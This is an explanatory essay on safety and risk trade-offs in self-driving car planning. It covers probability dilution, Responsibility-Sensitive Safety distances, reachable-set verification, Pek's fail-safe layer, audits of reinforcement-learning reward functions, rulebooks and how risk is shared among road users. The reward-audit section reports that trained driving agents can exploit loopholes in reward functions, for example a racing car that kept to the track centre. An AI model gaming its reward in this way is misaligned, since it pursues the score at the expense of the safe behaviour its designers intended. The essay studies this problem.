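Greater uncertainty can make a car less careful. Serfling and colleagues call this effect probability dilution: a prediction is so spread out that the estimated risk at any one place falls below the limit. Suppose the car will occupy a square 2 metres wide, and the prediction of a pedestrian's position is centred on that square. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction, the probability that the pedestrian is in the square is about 91%. At 5 metres it is 2.5%, and at 30 metres it is 0.07%. If the limit is 0.1%, the car may drive on in the last case because the pedestrian's position is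 so uncertain.

Serfling and colleagues use the Brier score and similar measures to compare a planner's predicted collision probabilities with what happens as the robot moves. They tested their own planner, which accounts for errors in both the robot's position and the predictions, on a small simulated robot moving at up to 1 m/s in a corridor of pedestrians. In the most crowded scenes, its success rate was nearly 28% higher than that of earlier planners. They also cite several studies in which collisions were much rarer than the limit allowed, so errors in the estimated probability can make a robot too cautious as well as too bold.

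Checking a strict limit on the road takes a lot of data. Engineers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a collision to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.001. For the fleet limit of 2.7 in a billion, they would need about 1.1 billion such encounters.

### Choosing the limit

A limit on probability is useful when people disagree about C, because they can agree on a maximum risk without first assigning a value to an injury. A regulator can also state such a limit in one sentence.

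The limit still implies a weight for harm relative to delay, and that weight varies from place to place. At the van, a limit of 0.001 makes the car give up 1.67 seconds whenever p is above 0.001. An expected-cost planner would do the same if C were about 1,670 seconds, or 28 minutes. On a street where slowing down takes 10 seconds, the same limit corresponds to a C of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A pedestrian's injury is no worse on the second street, so someone has to decide whether the car should apply the same risk limit everywhere or the same C.

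## Guarantees against the worst case

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) looked for an alternative to a strict limit on collision probability, partly because of the amount of driving needed to check one. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and argue that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Checking that a car is that safe would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

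Worst-case methods replace probabilities with bounds on what other road users can do, such as how hard they can brake. The car must be safe against everything within those bounds, however unlikely.

Even this approach cannot protect the car from everything, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop the vehicles around it from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye therefore aim to guarantee only that the car never causes an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

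### The RSS following distance

Suppose the car follows another vehicle in the same lane. In the worst case, the vehicle in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind speeds up until it responds, then brakes only as hard as the model requires. The smallest safe gap between them is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − u²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The terms are:

- vρ, the distance the rear car covers at its present speed v during its response time ρ
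- ½aρ², the extra distance if it accelerates at the maximum rate a during that time
- (v + aρ)²/(2b_min), its braking distance from the higher speed, at the minimum required deceleration b_min
- u²/(2b_max), the distance the front car travels while braking from speed u at the maximum assumed deceleration b_max, which the formula subtracts because it gives the rear car more room

The formula only has to compare where the two cars stop, because the gap between them is smallest either at the start or at the end. The front car brakes harder, so after their speeds match, it is the slower car and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

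For example, if both cars travel at 12 m/s and the response time is 0.5 seconds, with a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 6.00 + 0.25 + 14.08 − 9.00, or about 11.3 metres.

If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 7.2 metres instead of 9, and the rear car may hit it at about 4.6 m/s. The collision happens only if the rear car speeds up during its response time. If it holds its speed, it stops about half a metre short of the front car.

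In the model, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. The rear car may then accelerate at a rate of up to a during the response time, after which it must brake at b_min or more for as long as the gap remains too short. If it is stationary, it must not start moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. A collision can happen only after the gap falls below d, and at that moment the rear car still has enough room to stop. The danger ends when the gap is long enough again or the rear car has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short.

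*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that no such collisions occur in its model. It also translates the model into Python and derives monitors from the model to measure how well simulated cars agree with it.

RSS extends the same reasoning to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. The car checks its distance from each road user separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. It must also compensate for other people's mistakes. If another driver drifts into its lane, the car must brake or swerve if that would avoid the collision without causing another. If it has a green light but someone is stuck in the junction, it must wait.

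### Everywhere another road user could be

RSS reduces the worst case to a formula for distance. A more general method calculates a reachable set, which contains every position another road user could occupy at a given time. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² will be between 6 and 14 metres further on after one second. After two seconds, it will be between 6.25 metres further on, if it braked to a stop, and 36 metres, if it accelerated throughout.

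Because the sets grow so quickly, planners often assume that other people obey some traffic rules. If the vehicle in this example obeys a speed limit of 14 m/s, it can travel at most 27 metres in two seconds. If it also stays in its lane, the planner can remove the neighbouring lanes from the set.

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) accept a plan if the space the car will occupy never overlaps the space that others could occupy at the same moment. They tested the method in drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Their guarantee covers only the behaviour and measurement errors included in the model.

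Calculating the exact set can take too long, so planners use a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. A planner may then reject a safe plan, but it cannot approve an unsafe one as long as the assumptions hold. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with coarse shapes that give a quick, cautious answer, then refine them if time remains.

Reachable sets can be so large that the car has no safe way to keep driving. Nolte, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Representing the Unknown*, describe a two-lane street with a parked van on the right and an oncoming vehicle. They assume that hidden pedestrians may already be moving at 1.3 m/s and that no traffic rule restricts the oncoming vehicle. After one second, the space that others might occupy begins 5 metres in front of the car. At 10 m/s, the car needs 5.56 metres to stop even if it brakes very hard,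 at 9 m/s², with no reaction time, so no plan at that speed is guaranteed to be safe. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the only safe action is to stop, and that a car driven this way would stop so often that people would not accept it.

### Checking a plan before driving it

Early methods for verifying a car's plans as it drives could reject a dangerous plan without providing a safe one to replace it. According to Pek, many were also too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second, and could not guarantee safety beyond a limited period. In his dissertation, he addresses these problems by having the car store a verified backup plan.

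Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, adds a safety layer between the planner and the controller. The planner can work in any way, including by machine learning, because the layer checks only the trajectory it produces. In each planning cycle, the layer does the following:

1. It predicts all the positions that other road users could reach by legal behaviour, allowing for measurement error.
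2. It calculates which states are invariably safe, meaning that the car could stay out of collisions indefinitely from there. Examples are standing still in a safe area and following another vehicle at a safe distance.
3. It finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car is still in such a state.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that brakes or swerves, avoids every position from step 1 and ends in an invariably safe state.
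5. If it finds one in time, it stores the safe part of the intended trajectory together with the fail-safe trajectory, and lets the car drive the safe part.

If the check fails or takes too long, the car drives the fail-safe trajectory stored in the previous cycle. That trajectory is still valid because the prediction used to compute it covered everything other road users could legally do. The layer keeps checking new plans while the car brakes or swerves, and returns control to the planner as soon as one passes.

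The proof is again by induction. The car starts in a safe state, usually standing still, and its first fail-safe trajectory is to stay there. In each later cycle, the car has either a newly verified plan with its own fail-safe trajectory or the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle. The car also has a stored trajectory to follow if the safety computer has a fault.

### Results on a test track and in recorded traffic

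Pek ran 127 experiments with a BMW on a fenced track over two days in August 2018. The stationary obstacles were foam dummies, and software added the moving vehicles and pedestrians to what the car detected. In some runs, he used a planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one of these, the planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it, and the safety layer stopped the BMW just before it hit the foam car. In another experiment, the BMW swerved around a simulated pedestrian at 12.2 m/s.

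He also recorded three situations in real traffic around Munich and ran the planner and safety layer on them afterwards:

- **A left turn.** The car had to give way to oncoming vehicles and a possible cyclist. Between 2.4 and 5.4 seconds, the layer could not rule out a collision, so it prepared to stop the car before the junction. After the cyclist had passed, it approved the turn ahead of the oncoming traffic.
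- **A lane change in dense traffic.** A vehicle approaching in the left lane could legally have accelerated and closed the gap. The fail-safe trajectory returned the car to the right lane, where the driver behind had to keep a safe distance. The car never needed to use it.
- **A pedestrian looking at his phone.** The man was walking along the pavement and then crossed in front of the car. The layer slowed the car in time and let it speed up again once he had crossed.

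Pek repeated the left turn and the pedestrian scenario with two other planners, one of which ignored everyone else on the road. The layer prevented collisions whichever of the three planners was used. It had to intervene much more often with the planner that ignored other people, and at the junction the car braked at up to 6 m/s². In the pedestrian scenario, the car still averaged a slightly higher speed with this planner than with the original one, 6.36 against 6.09 m/s.

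The recorded scenarios show that the method can handle real road layouts and traffic, but they are weak evidence about how often it would fail, because there were only three and people in a recording cannot react when the car behaves differently. Pek's legal rules include the assumption that pedestrians do not cross in front of passing vehicles. The pedestrian result also depended on him switching that assumption off for this man beforehand, so that the car would anticipate a crossing. He suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions, but the guarantee would then depend on that module recognising which pedestrians might break the rule.

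In another test, Pek used the safe states to restrict a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, on a simulated three-lane highway. The agent had no collisions in ten runs of about 500 seconds each, and averaged 17.3 m/s against a desired speed of 19.5 m/s. When he switched the restriction off, the agent crashed in nine of the ten runs. The agent had trained with the restriction on and had no need to learn to avoid collisions, so the restriction might make less difference with another planner.

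If the assumptions hold, the layer's only possible mistake is to intervene when there is no danger. Pek reports that in further tests on recorded traffic, the layer did not make the car overly cautious. An intervention can still be uncomfortable, because the layer waits until the last safe moment and then has to brake or swerve harder than a planner that acted earlier would.

### Safety filters in general

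Pek's layer is one kind of runtime safety filter, a program that checks a planner's commands while the car drives and changes any that would make the car unsafe. In the general form that Zheng and colleagues describe, the filter keeps the car inside a control-invariant set, a set of safe states in which the car always has at least one control input that keeps it in the set. A car travelling at 12 m/s towards a wall 5 metres away is outside the set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet, because it can't brake hard enough to avoid the crash.

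Some filters adjust the command so that the car can continue its task, while others abandon the task and bring the car to a safe stop. Both must account for the car's situation. In Zheng and colleagues' example of a blocked view, the obstruction doesn't change how the car moves, but fewer of the car's states are safe because someone may be hidden. A filter that did not detect the obstruction would use the larger set of safe states and allow too high a speed.

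A filter can also give a planner more time to decide. Manas and Paschke let their planner skip an optimisation when, for example, a nearby driver's two most likely choices have similar probabilities. The car then applies a simple control input for 0.1 seconds if a safety check confirms enough clearance. The planner's predictions, unlike a reachable set, may leave out something the driver could do.

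### The worst-case speed at the parked van

With the reaction time and braking used in the van example, the car can stop within 12 metres if its speed v satisfies

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 12

Multiplying by 12 and solving for equality gives v = −3 + √153, or about 9.4 m/s. A filter would leave a request for 9 m/s unchanged and reduce a request for 12 m/s to 9.4 m/s.

The calculation uses neither p nor C. A chance constraint leads to the same speed when p is above its limit, but the worst-case rule requires that speed at every van. The car then takes 6.4 seconds to cover the 60 metres, 1.4 seconds longer than at 12 m/s. If p were one in a million, a planner minimising expected cost would accept that delay only if its cost for a collision were higher than for a delay of 1.4 million seconds, or about 16 days. A contingency plan can shorten the delay without weakening the guarantee. If the view opens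 after 30 metres and nobody is there, the car can speed up to 12 m/s and lose only 0.7 seconds.

The 12 metres are an assumption too. How far ahead of the car a person can appear depends on how fast they might move and how much space there is between the van and the car's path. The permitted speed falls quickly as the distance shrinks:

| Shortest distance at which someone may step out | Highest safe speed | Time for 60 m |
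|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 9.4 m/s | 6.4 s |
| 8 m | 7.2 m/s | 8.3 s |
| 4 m | 4.5 m/s | 13.2 s |
| 2 m | 2.7 m/s | 21.9 s |

If someone could step out directly in front of the bumper, no speed above zero would be safe.

In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this result by letting the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not step into its path. The car may then pass the van at 12 m/s. Worst-case reasoning therefore supports either speed, depending on what the designers assume about the pedestrian.

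### What the guarantee depends on

A safety proof applies on the road only if its assumptions are true there. On a wet street where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the safe speed at the van is 8 m/s. A car that still calculates its speed for braking at 6 m/s² would approach at 9.4 m/s and hit the pedestrian at about 5.4 m/s.

The car must also perceive its surroundings correctly. Nolte and colleagues criticise the core argument of RSS for assuming that every sensor works. To guard against sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting each object with at least two independent subsystems. If each made a dangerous error once in about 30,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and engineers could check each subsystem with far less data than they would need to test the two together. The calculation fails if the errors are related, for example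 because heavy rain affects both subsystems.

The method also depends on probability because measurements have errors. Pek uses the standard deviations from the car's tracking software to set an interval for each measured quantity, and treats the interval as a firm bound. If the errors follow a bell curve, an interval of one standard deviation on each side misses 32% of them, and an interval of three misses 0.3%. Widening the interval makes the guarantee more reliable but also makes the car more cautious.

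The fallback must itself be safe. In one of Pek's examples, another vehicle cuts in while an obstacle blocks the left lane, and the car can escape only onto the hard shoulder. He recommends that the law allow this, since the car otherwise has no legal way out. A manoeuvre meant to reach a safe place can also do harm, as when a robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

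### Deciding what is reasonable

A self-driving car could prevent almost any collision by assuming worse behaviour from others and driving more slowly. Designers therefore have to choose which behaviour the car may ignore. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes reachable sets that leave out any behaviour that would make the other person solely responsible for an accident. Nolte and colleagues compare such choices to the "principle of trust" in traffic law, which lets drivers rely on others to behave reasonably. They question whether that principle should apply to a computer, and note that a guarantee based on it is weaker.

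The choice involves the same trade-off as C. In the following example, assuming that the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 lengthens the safe gap by 1.8 metres at 12 m/s and by about 11 metres at 30 m/s, so fewer cars fit on the road. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to treat the front car as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that regulation should set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly says that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

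Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sometimes appeal to common practice. For example, they consider a vehicle in front that swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who can brake at 10 m/s² would need a gap of about 45 metres to be ready for this. They reject that requirement because people commonly drive much closer. But common practice also includes tailgating, so it shows what risk drivers tolerate, not how much they should accept. If the collision happens, it is possible that neither car involved is responsible under RSS, but this does not make the injuries any less severe.

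A car can also avoid responsibility without avoiding harm. In another RSS example, a pedestrian waits at a red light and the car has a green one. The car may approach at normal speed, and if the person steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible. A planner that minimised expected cost would slow down if the person seemed likely enough to step out. RSS allows this but does not require it. The full guarantee of no collisions also depends on all road users complying, and *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, states its formal guarantees for that case.

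Defenders of RSS can reply that every planner makes assumptions and that those in RSS are open to inspection. A presentation hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, describes RSS as a transparent, technology-neutral benchmark that regulators could use to assess any company's cars. A regulator can compare an assumed braking limit of 8 m/s² with records of real braking, but it is much harder to check a preference encoded in a neural network. After a crash, investigators can also determine whether someone exceeded the assumed limits or the car failed to respond as required.

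The engineering association IEEE followed this approach in its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846. The standard lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must include assumptions about, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake, but does not set the numerical limits. Two companies can therefore follow the standard while their cars leave different gaps to the vehicle ahead or pass the same van at different speeds.

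## Writing the objective down

The objective in the van example has two terms, travel time and collisions, and one weight, C. A real car needs a longer one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list eight things it should measure: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car, including pollution. Designers usually put a number on each item, multiply it by a weight and add up the results:

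R = w₁ × progress − w₂ × harm − w₃ × law-breaking − w₄ × discomfort − …

### Putting numbers on good driving

A designer could reward progress by giving the car the same amount for every metre of the route. Knox and colleagues test this idea on two taxi services. One always drops its passengers off halfway, while the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both earn the same average reward, but the researchers would much rather use the service that cancels.

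Penalties for breaking the law come in several units, such as fines, hours in court and time in prison. Comfort is even harder to define. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes late, even if the car detected the hazard long before. Asking passengers to rate every ride would be intrusive, so Knox and colleagues suggest it may be better to check whether passengers use the service again.

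The weights have to convert these quantities into one unit. Knox and colleagues suggest money, partly because governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. If an hour of delay costs $20 and one in 20 collisions at the van is fatal, C is 580,000 × 0.05 = 29,000 hours, or about 104 million seconds. The car should then slow down whenever p is above about 1 in 63 million. Even if both assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten, C would be far above the 100 and 1,000 seconds in the earlier examples.

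### An audit of published reward functions

Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximize reward, so mistakes in the reward function affect everything the program learns. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They reconstructed ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and developed eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

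| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward depends on how the car drives as well as on what happens | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips differently from the way people would | 7 of the 9 rewards tested |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 rewards tested |
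| Learnable loophole | The trained car gains reward by driving badly | One racing car kept to the middle of the track when another line was better |
| Missing attribute | The reward has no term for something people care about | No count; without a comfort term, for example, the car may accelerate harshly |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same harm | No count; collision and repair penalties can overlap |
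| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping means adding bonuses and penalties to guide how the car drives. It speeds up learning because the program gets feedback long before the end of a trip. The rewards in the 13 papers encouraged behaviour such as overtaking, steering straight and staying near the centre of the lane. These habits usually go with good driving, but a car that maximises the rewards will keep to them even when they do harm. For example, moving towards the middle of the road to see behind the van saved an average of 0.26 seconds. A penalty equivalent to 0.3 seconds for leaving the lane centre would stop the car from making that move.

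Some forms of shaping cannot change which policy is best. In one of them, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s) for how promising it is, and after each step adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. With γ = 1, these additions sum to the score of the last state minus the score of the first. If the designer sets the score to zero wherever a trip can end, the total is the same for every trip from the same starting point. A car that gains a bonus by approaching the lane centre has to pay it back later. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the shaped rewards closely. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward, and none discussed a guarantee of this kind.

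For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. One of them, from *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2019), adds the car's speed in metres per second to its score every tenth of a second and deducts 10 points for a collision. At 5 m/s, the car gains 10 points in 0.2 seconds of driving, which is enough to offset a collision. On a 125-metre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 601.5, and a car that stays parked until time runs out scores −50.

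### How many crashes a reward function accepts

Two of the nine rewards did rank staying parked above crashing. To find out how much risk they would accept, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the level of risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. Let q be the probability that a trip succeeds, and suppose that the car otherwise crashes halfway. If G is the total reward for a trip, the two options are equal when

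G(parked) = q × G(success) + (1 − q) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

q/(1 − q) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

A trip that ends in a crash covers half the distance, so the distance per collision is (q/(1 − q) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a car to cross junctions with blocked views. The car's reward is 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate the total scores as 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. On these estimates, a car that made about 5.1 successful crossings per crash (9.1/1.8) would average −1 per attempt, the same as a car that never set off. With a route of about 20 metres, that means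 a crash every 110 metres.

The most cautious reward came from *LeTS-Drive* (2019), which makes the collision penalty grow with the square of the car's speed. Its indifference point was one collision per 1.02 km. At that rate, the car would crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. (Knox and colleagues print a crash score of −515.71 for *LeTS-Drive*, but their formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that fits their result.)

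The factor of 2,000 is rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume the route's length and compared simulated collisions with crashes reported to the police. But even if the factor is ten times too high, a crash rate 200 times that of a drunk teenager would still be acceptable under the reward.

A program that starts out driving badly may learn from a large collision penalty never to move, so researchers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can begin training with a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

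The same test applies to C in the van example. Suppose a 5-kilometre trip takes 600 seconds, cancelling it is as bad as losing 1,200 seconds, and every collision carries a penalty of C seconds. With C = 1,000, the scores are −600 for success, −1,200 for staying parked and −1,300 for a crash. Staying parked scores 100 more than a crash and 600 less than success, so the ratio is 100/600, and driving breaks even with staying parked at six crashes for every successful trip. C would have to be about 60 million for the objective to require 500,000 km between collisions. Engineers might not notice the error in the van example, because a car with C = 1,000 still slows down as it should when p = 0.01.

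### Newer reward functions

A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found many of the same problems. It sorted reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Many of the rewards it reviewed, some of which were also in the earlier audit, deduct the same amount for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Speed-based terms can reward the car for driving away from its destination. Nine of the papers had no comfort term, and two penalised hard braking, which may be needed to prevent a collision.

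Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a collision penalty that depends on severity, plus a continuous penalty for risky situations. The second penalty could use time to collision, the time left before an impact if nobody changes course or speed. By the standard of Knox and colleagues, this is reward shaping, because a near miss is not itself an injury. A designer could justify the penalty by arguing that near misses frighten people. Its weight should then reflect only the harm of that fright, so that the car does not accept a small risk of serious injury to avoid many harmless close passes.

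### Ordering the rules instead of weighting them

A weighted sum, like the expected-cost rule, lets saved time make up for harm. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues replace the weights with priorities, a method they developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function r(x) that measures how badly an outcome x breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a harm rule might measure the energy transferred to human bodies. The designer gives some rules priority over others but doesn't have to rank every pair. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-priority rule that y breaks more badly than x.

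In one of their examples, a car meets a stationary obstacle, which could be the parked van. It has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the van | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: remain behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer than a |
| c: cross the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer than b |
| d: cross it with a wider detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

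Avoiding a blockage has the highest priority, and keeping the path short has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and neither has priority over the other. Path b is longer than path a, but a breaks the higher-priority rule about blockages, so b is better. Paths c and d differ only in length, and c is better because it is shorter.

The rulebook does not rank b against c because b passes too close to the van, c crosses the boundary, and neither rule has priority over the other. The designer can rank them by adding a priority. If clearance comes first, the order from best to worst is c, d, b, a. If lane keeping comes first, it is b, c, d, a. In planning tests by Censi and colleagues, the car crossed the boundary with the first order and stayed in its lane with the second.

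Two paths that cannot be compared may not be equally good. Suppose a planner starts with c and switches to another path whenever the new one is not worse. It can switch from c to b, because they are not comparable, and then from b to d for the same reason. It ends up with d, although c is better than d.

Strict priorities between rules can also make a crash worse. In one simulated test, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. One is in the opposite lane and the other is coming the wrong way down the car's own lane. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this leaves more distance for braking. If avoiding blame has priority, the car stays in its lane and collides at a higher speed, but is not at fault.

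Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their company's software. They estimate that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Adding a rule can change the existing rankings, but they prove that it won't if the new rule is placed below all the others.

### Rulebooks under outcome uncertainty

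The original rulebook compares outcomes that are already known, but a car has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives every rule a risk measure, such as the expected value, the worst case or CVaR, and a threshold. The new violation score is

max(risk − threshold, 0)

and the planner compares these scores by the same priorities as before.

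Suppose the collision rule at the van measures the square of the impact speed. If the car is driving at 12 m/s, the squared impact speed is 72, so the expected violation with p = 0.01 is 0.72. At 9 m/s the expected violation is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, driving at 12 m/s breaks the rule, so the car slows down. With a threshold of 1, both speeds satisfy the rule, and a lower-priority rule about delay favours 12 m/s.

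A car travelling at 10 m/s would hit the pedestrian at 4 m/s, so the expected violation is 0.16, which is below either threshold. The chance constraint ruled this speed out because it counted all collisions equally. But with a threshold of zero, any risk of a collision would outweigh any delay, as if C were infinite.

Wongpiromsarn gives an example in which slowing down increases the danger. A car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead, some of whom will take any slowing as an invitation to cross. The probabilities in the example are invented for illustration.

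| Plan | Probability of a collision | Impact speed squared | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | – | 0 |
| Keep speed and move 1 m sideways | 0 | – | 0 |

Avoiding collisions comes first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come last, with no priority between them. If the designer accepts a collision probability of 0.1%, the best plan is to keep going. With a stricter limit, the car should move sideways if the lane rule allows a deviation of 1 metre, and brake to a stop if it doesn't.

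Slowing gently is also the best plan if the designer judges collisions by the worst case, sets the threshold between 175 and 225, and does not allow a 1-metre shift. Its expected violation is almost eight times higher than for keeping speed, but its worst collision is less severe. Any of the four plans can therefore be best under the same order of priorities, depending on the risk measures and thresholds.

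Wongpiromsarn proves that the comparison is a preorder, so if plan A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The planner therefore cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. She also proves that if a rejected plan has a lower violation score than the best plan on one rule, then in at least some possible futures the best plan does better on another rule of equal, higher or non-comparable priority. Engineers can use this second rule to explain why the planner chose the best plan over the rejected one.

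The proofs do not show that the priorities, thresholds or probabilities are right. Two plans can also both be optimal if they tie on the higher-priority rules and one disturbs traffic less while the other is more comfortable. The manufacturer then has to add another way to choose between them. Existing planning algorithms for rulebooks work with expected values and with violations that add up along the route, so planners that use CVaR or the worst case may need different methods.

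### Who bears the risk

An objective can also affect who gets hurt. When the car moves towards the middle of the road to pass the van, it reduces the danger to a hidden pedestrian but brings its passengers closer to an oncoming vehicle. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) estimates the risk of each possible trajectory separately for each road user.

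They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To estimate harm, they first calculate how much the collision would change each party's speed:

change in A's speed = (mass of B / total mass) × relative speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 8.5 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 8.1 m/s and the car's by 0.4 m/s. A curve fitted to American crash records converts each speed change into a harm score between 0 and 1, based on the probability of serious injury. The model does not include age or sex.

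The planner discards trajectories above a maximum acceptable risk unless it has no alternative. For the rest, it adds the cost of delay and discomfort to a risk cost with four parts:

- the average risk to all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability
- a reduction in the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule

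A trajectory can reduce the difference between people's risks while raising the average. Suppose one trajectory gives a passenger a risk of 0.001 and a pedestrian a risk of 0.009, so the average is 0.005 and the difference is 0.008. A second trajectory raises the passenger's risk to 0.009 and leaves the pedestrian's unchanged, so the average is 0.009 and the difference is zero. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 0.013 for the first trajectory and 0.009 for the second. All else being equal, the planner would choose the second, although it increases the passenger's risk and helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A small enough weight on the difference would avoid the problem in this case.

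Averaging risk across road users also gives the car less reason to slow down for a person in danger when more bystanders are present. If one pedestrian has a risk of 0.01 and nobody else is in danger, the average is 0.005 with two road users in the scene and 0.001 with ten, but the penalty for delay does not shrink in the same way.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, comparing it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to the car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks, the car faced similar risk under the ethical and selfish planners, but other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less under the ethical one. But simulated collisions caused pedestrians and cyclists about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, though there were few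 collisions to compare. The researchers left the responsibility rule out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this method calculates everyone's risk from what the car knows. A driver with the car in their blind spot knows less about where it will go, so the same manoeuvre can be riskier from that driver's point of view. They compare three costs:

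- egoistic: the risk of a collision from the car's point of view
- altruistic: the risk from the points of view of other road users
- collective: the average of the two

They ran 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, in merging traffic and on a highway, with low, moderate and high uncertainty among other road users about how the car would move. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages are relative to different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net change, but the average of the two risk costs was never higher with the collective planner.

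The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting others much better. At the T-junction, it also drove less far and came closer to other vehicles:

| Planner at the T-junction | Average distance travelled | Average distance to the closest vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 52.3 m | 4.10 m |
| Collective | 51.7–52.0 m | 4.10–4.24 m |
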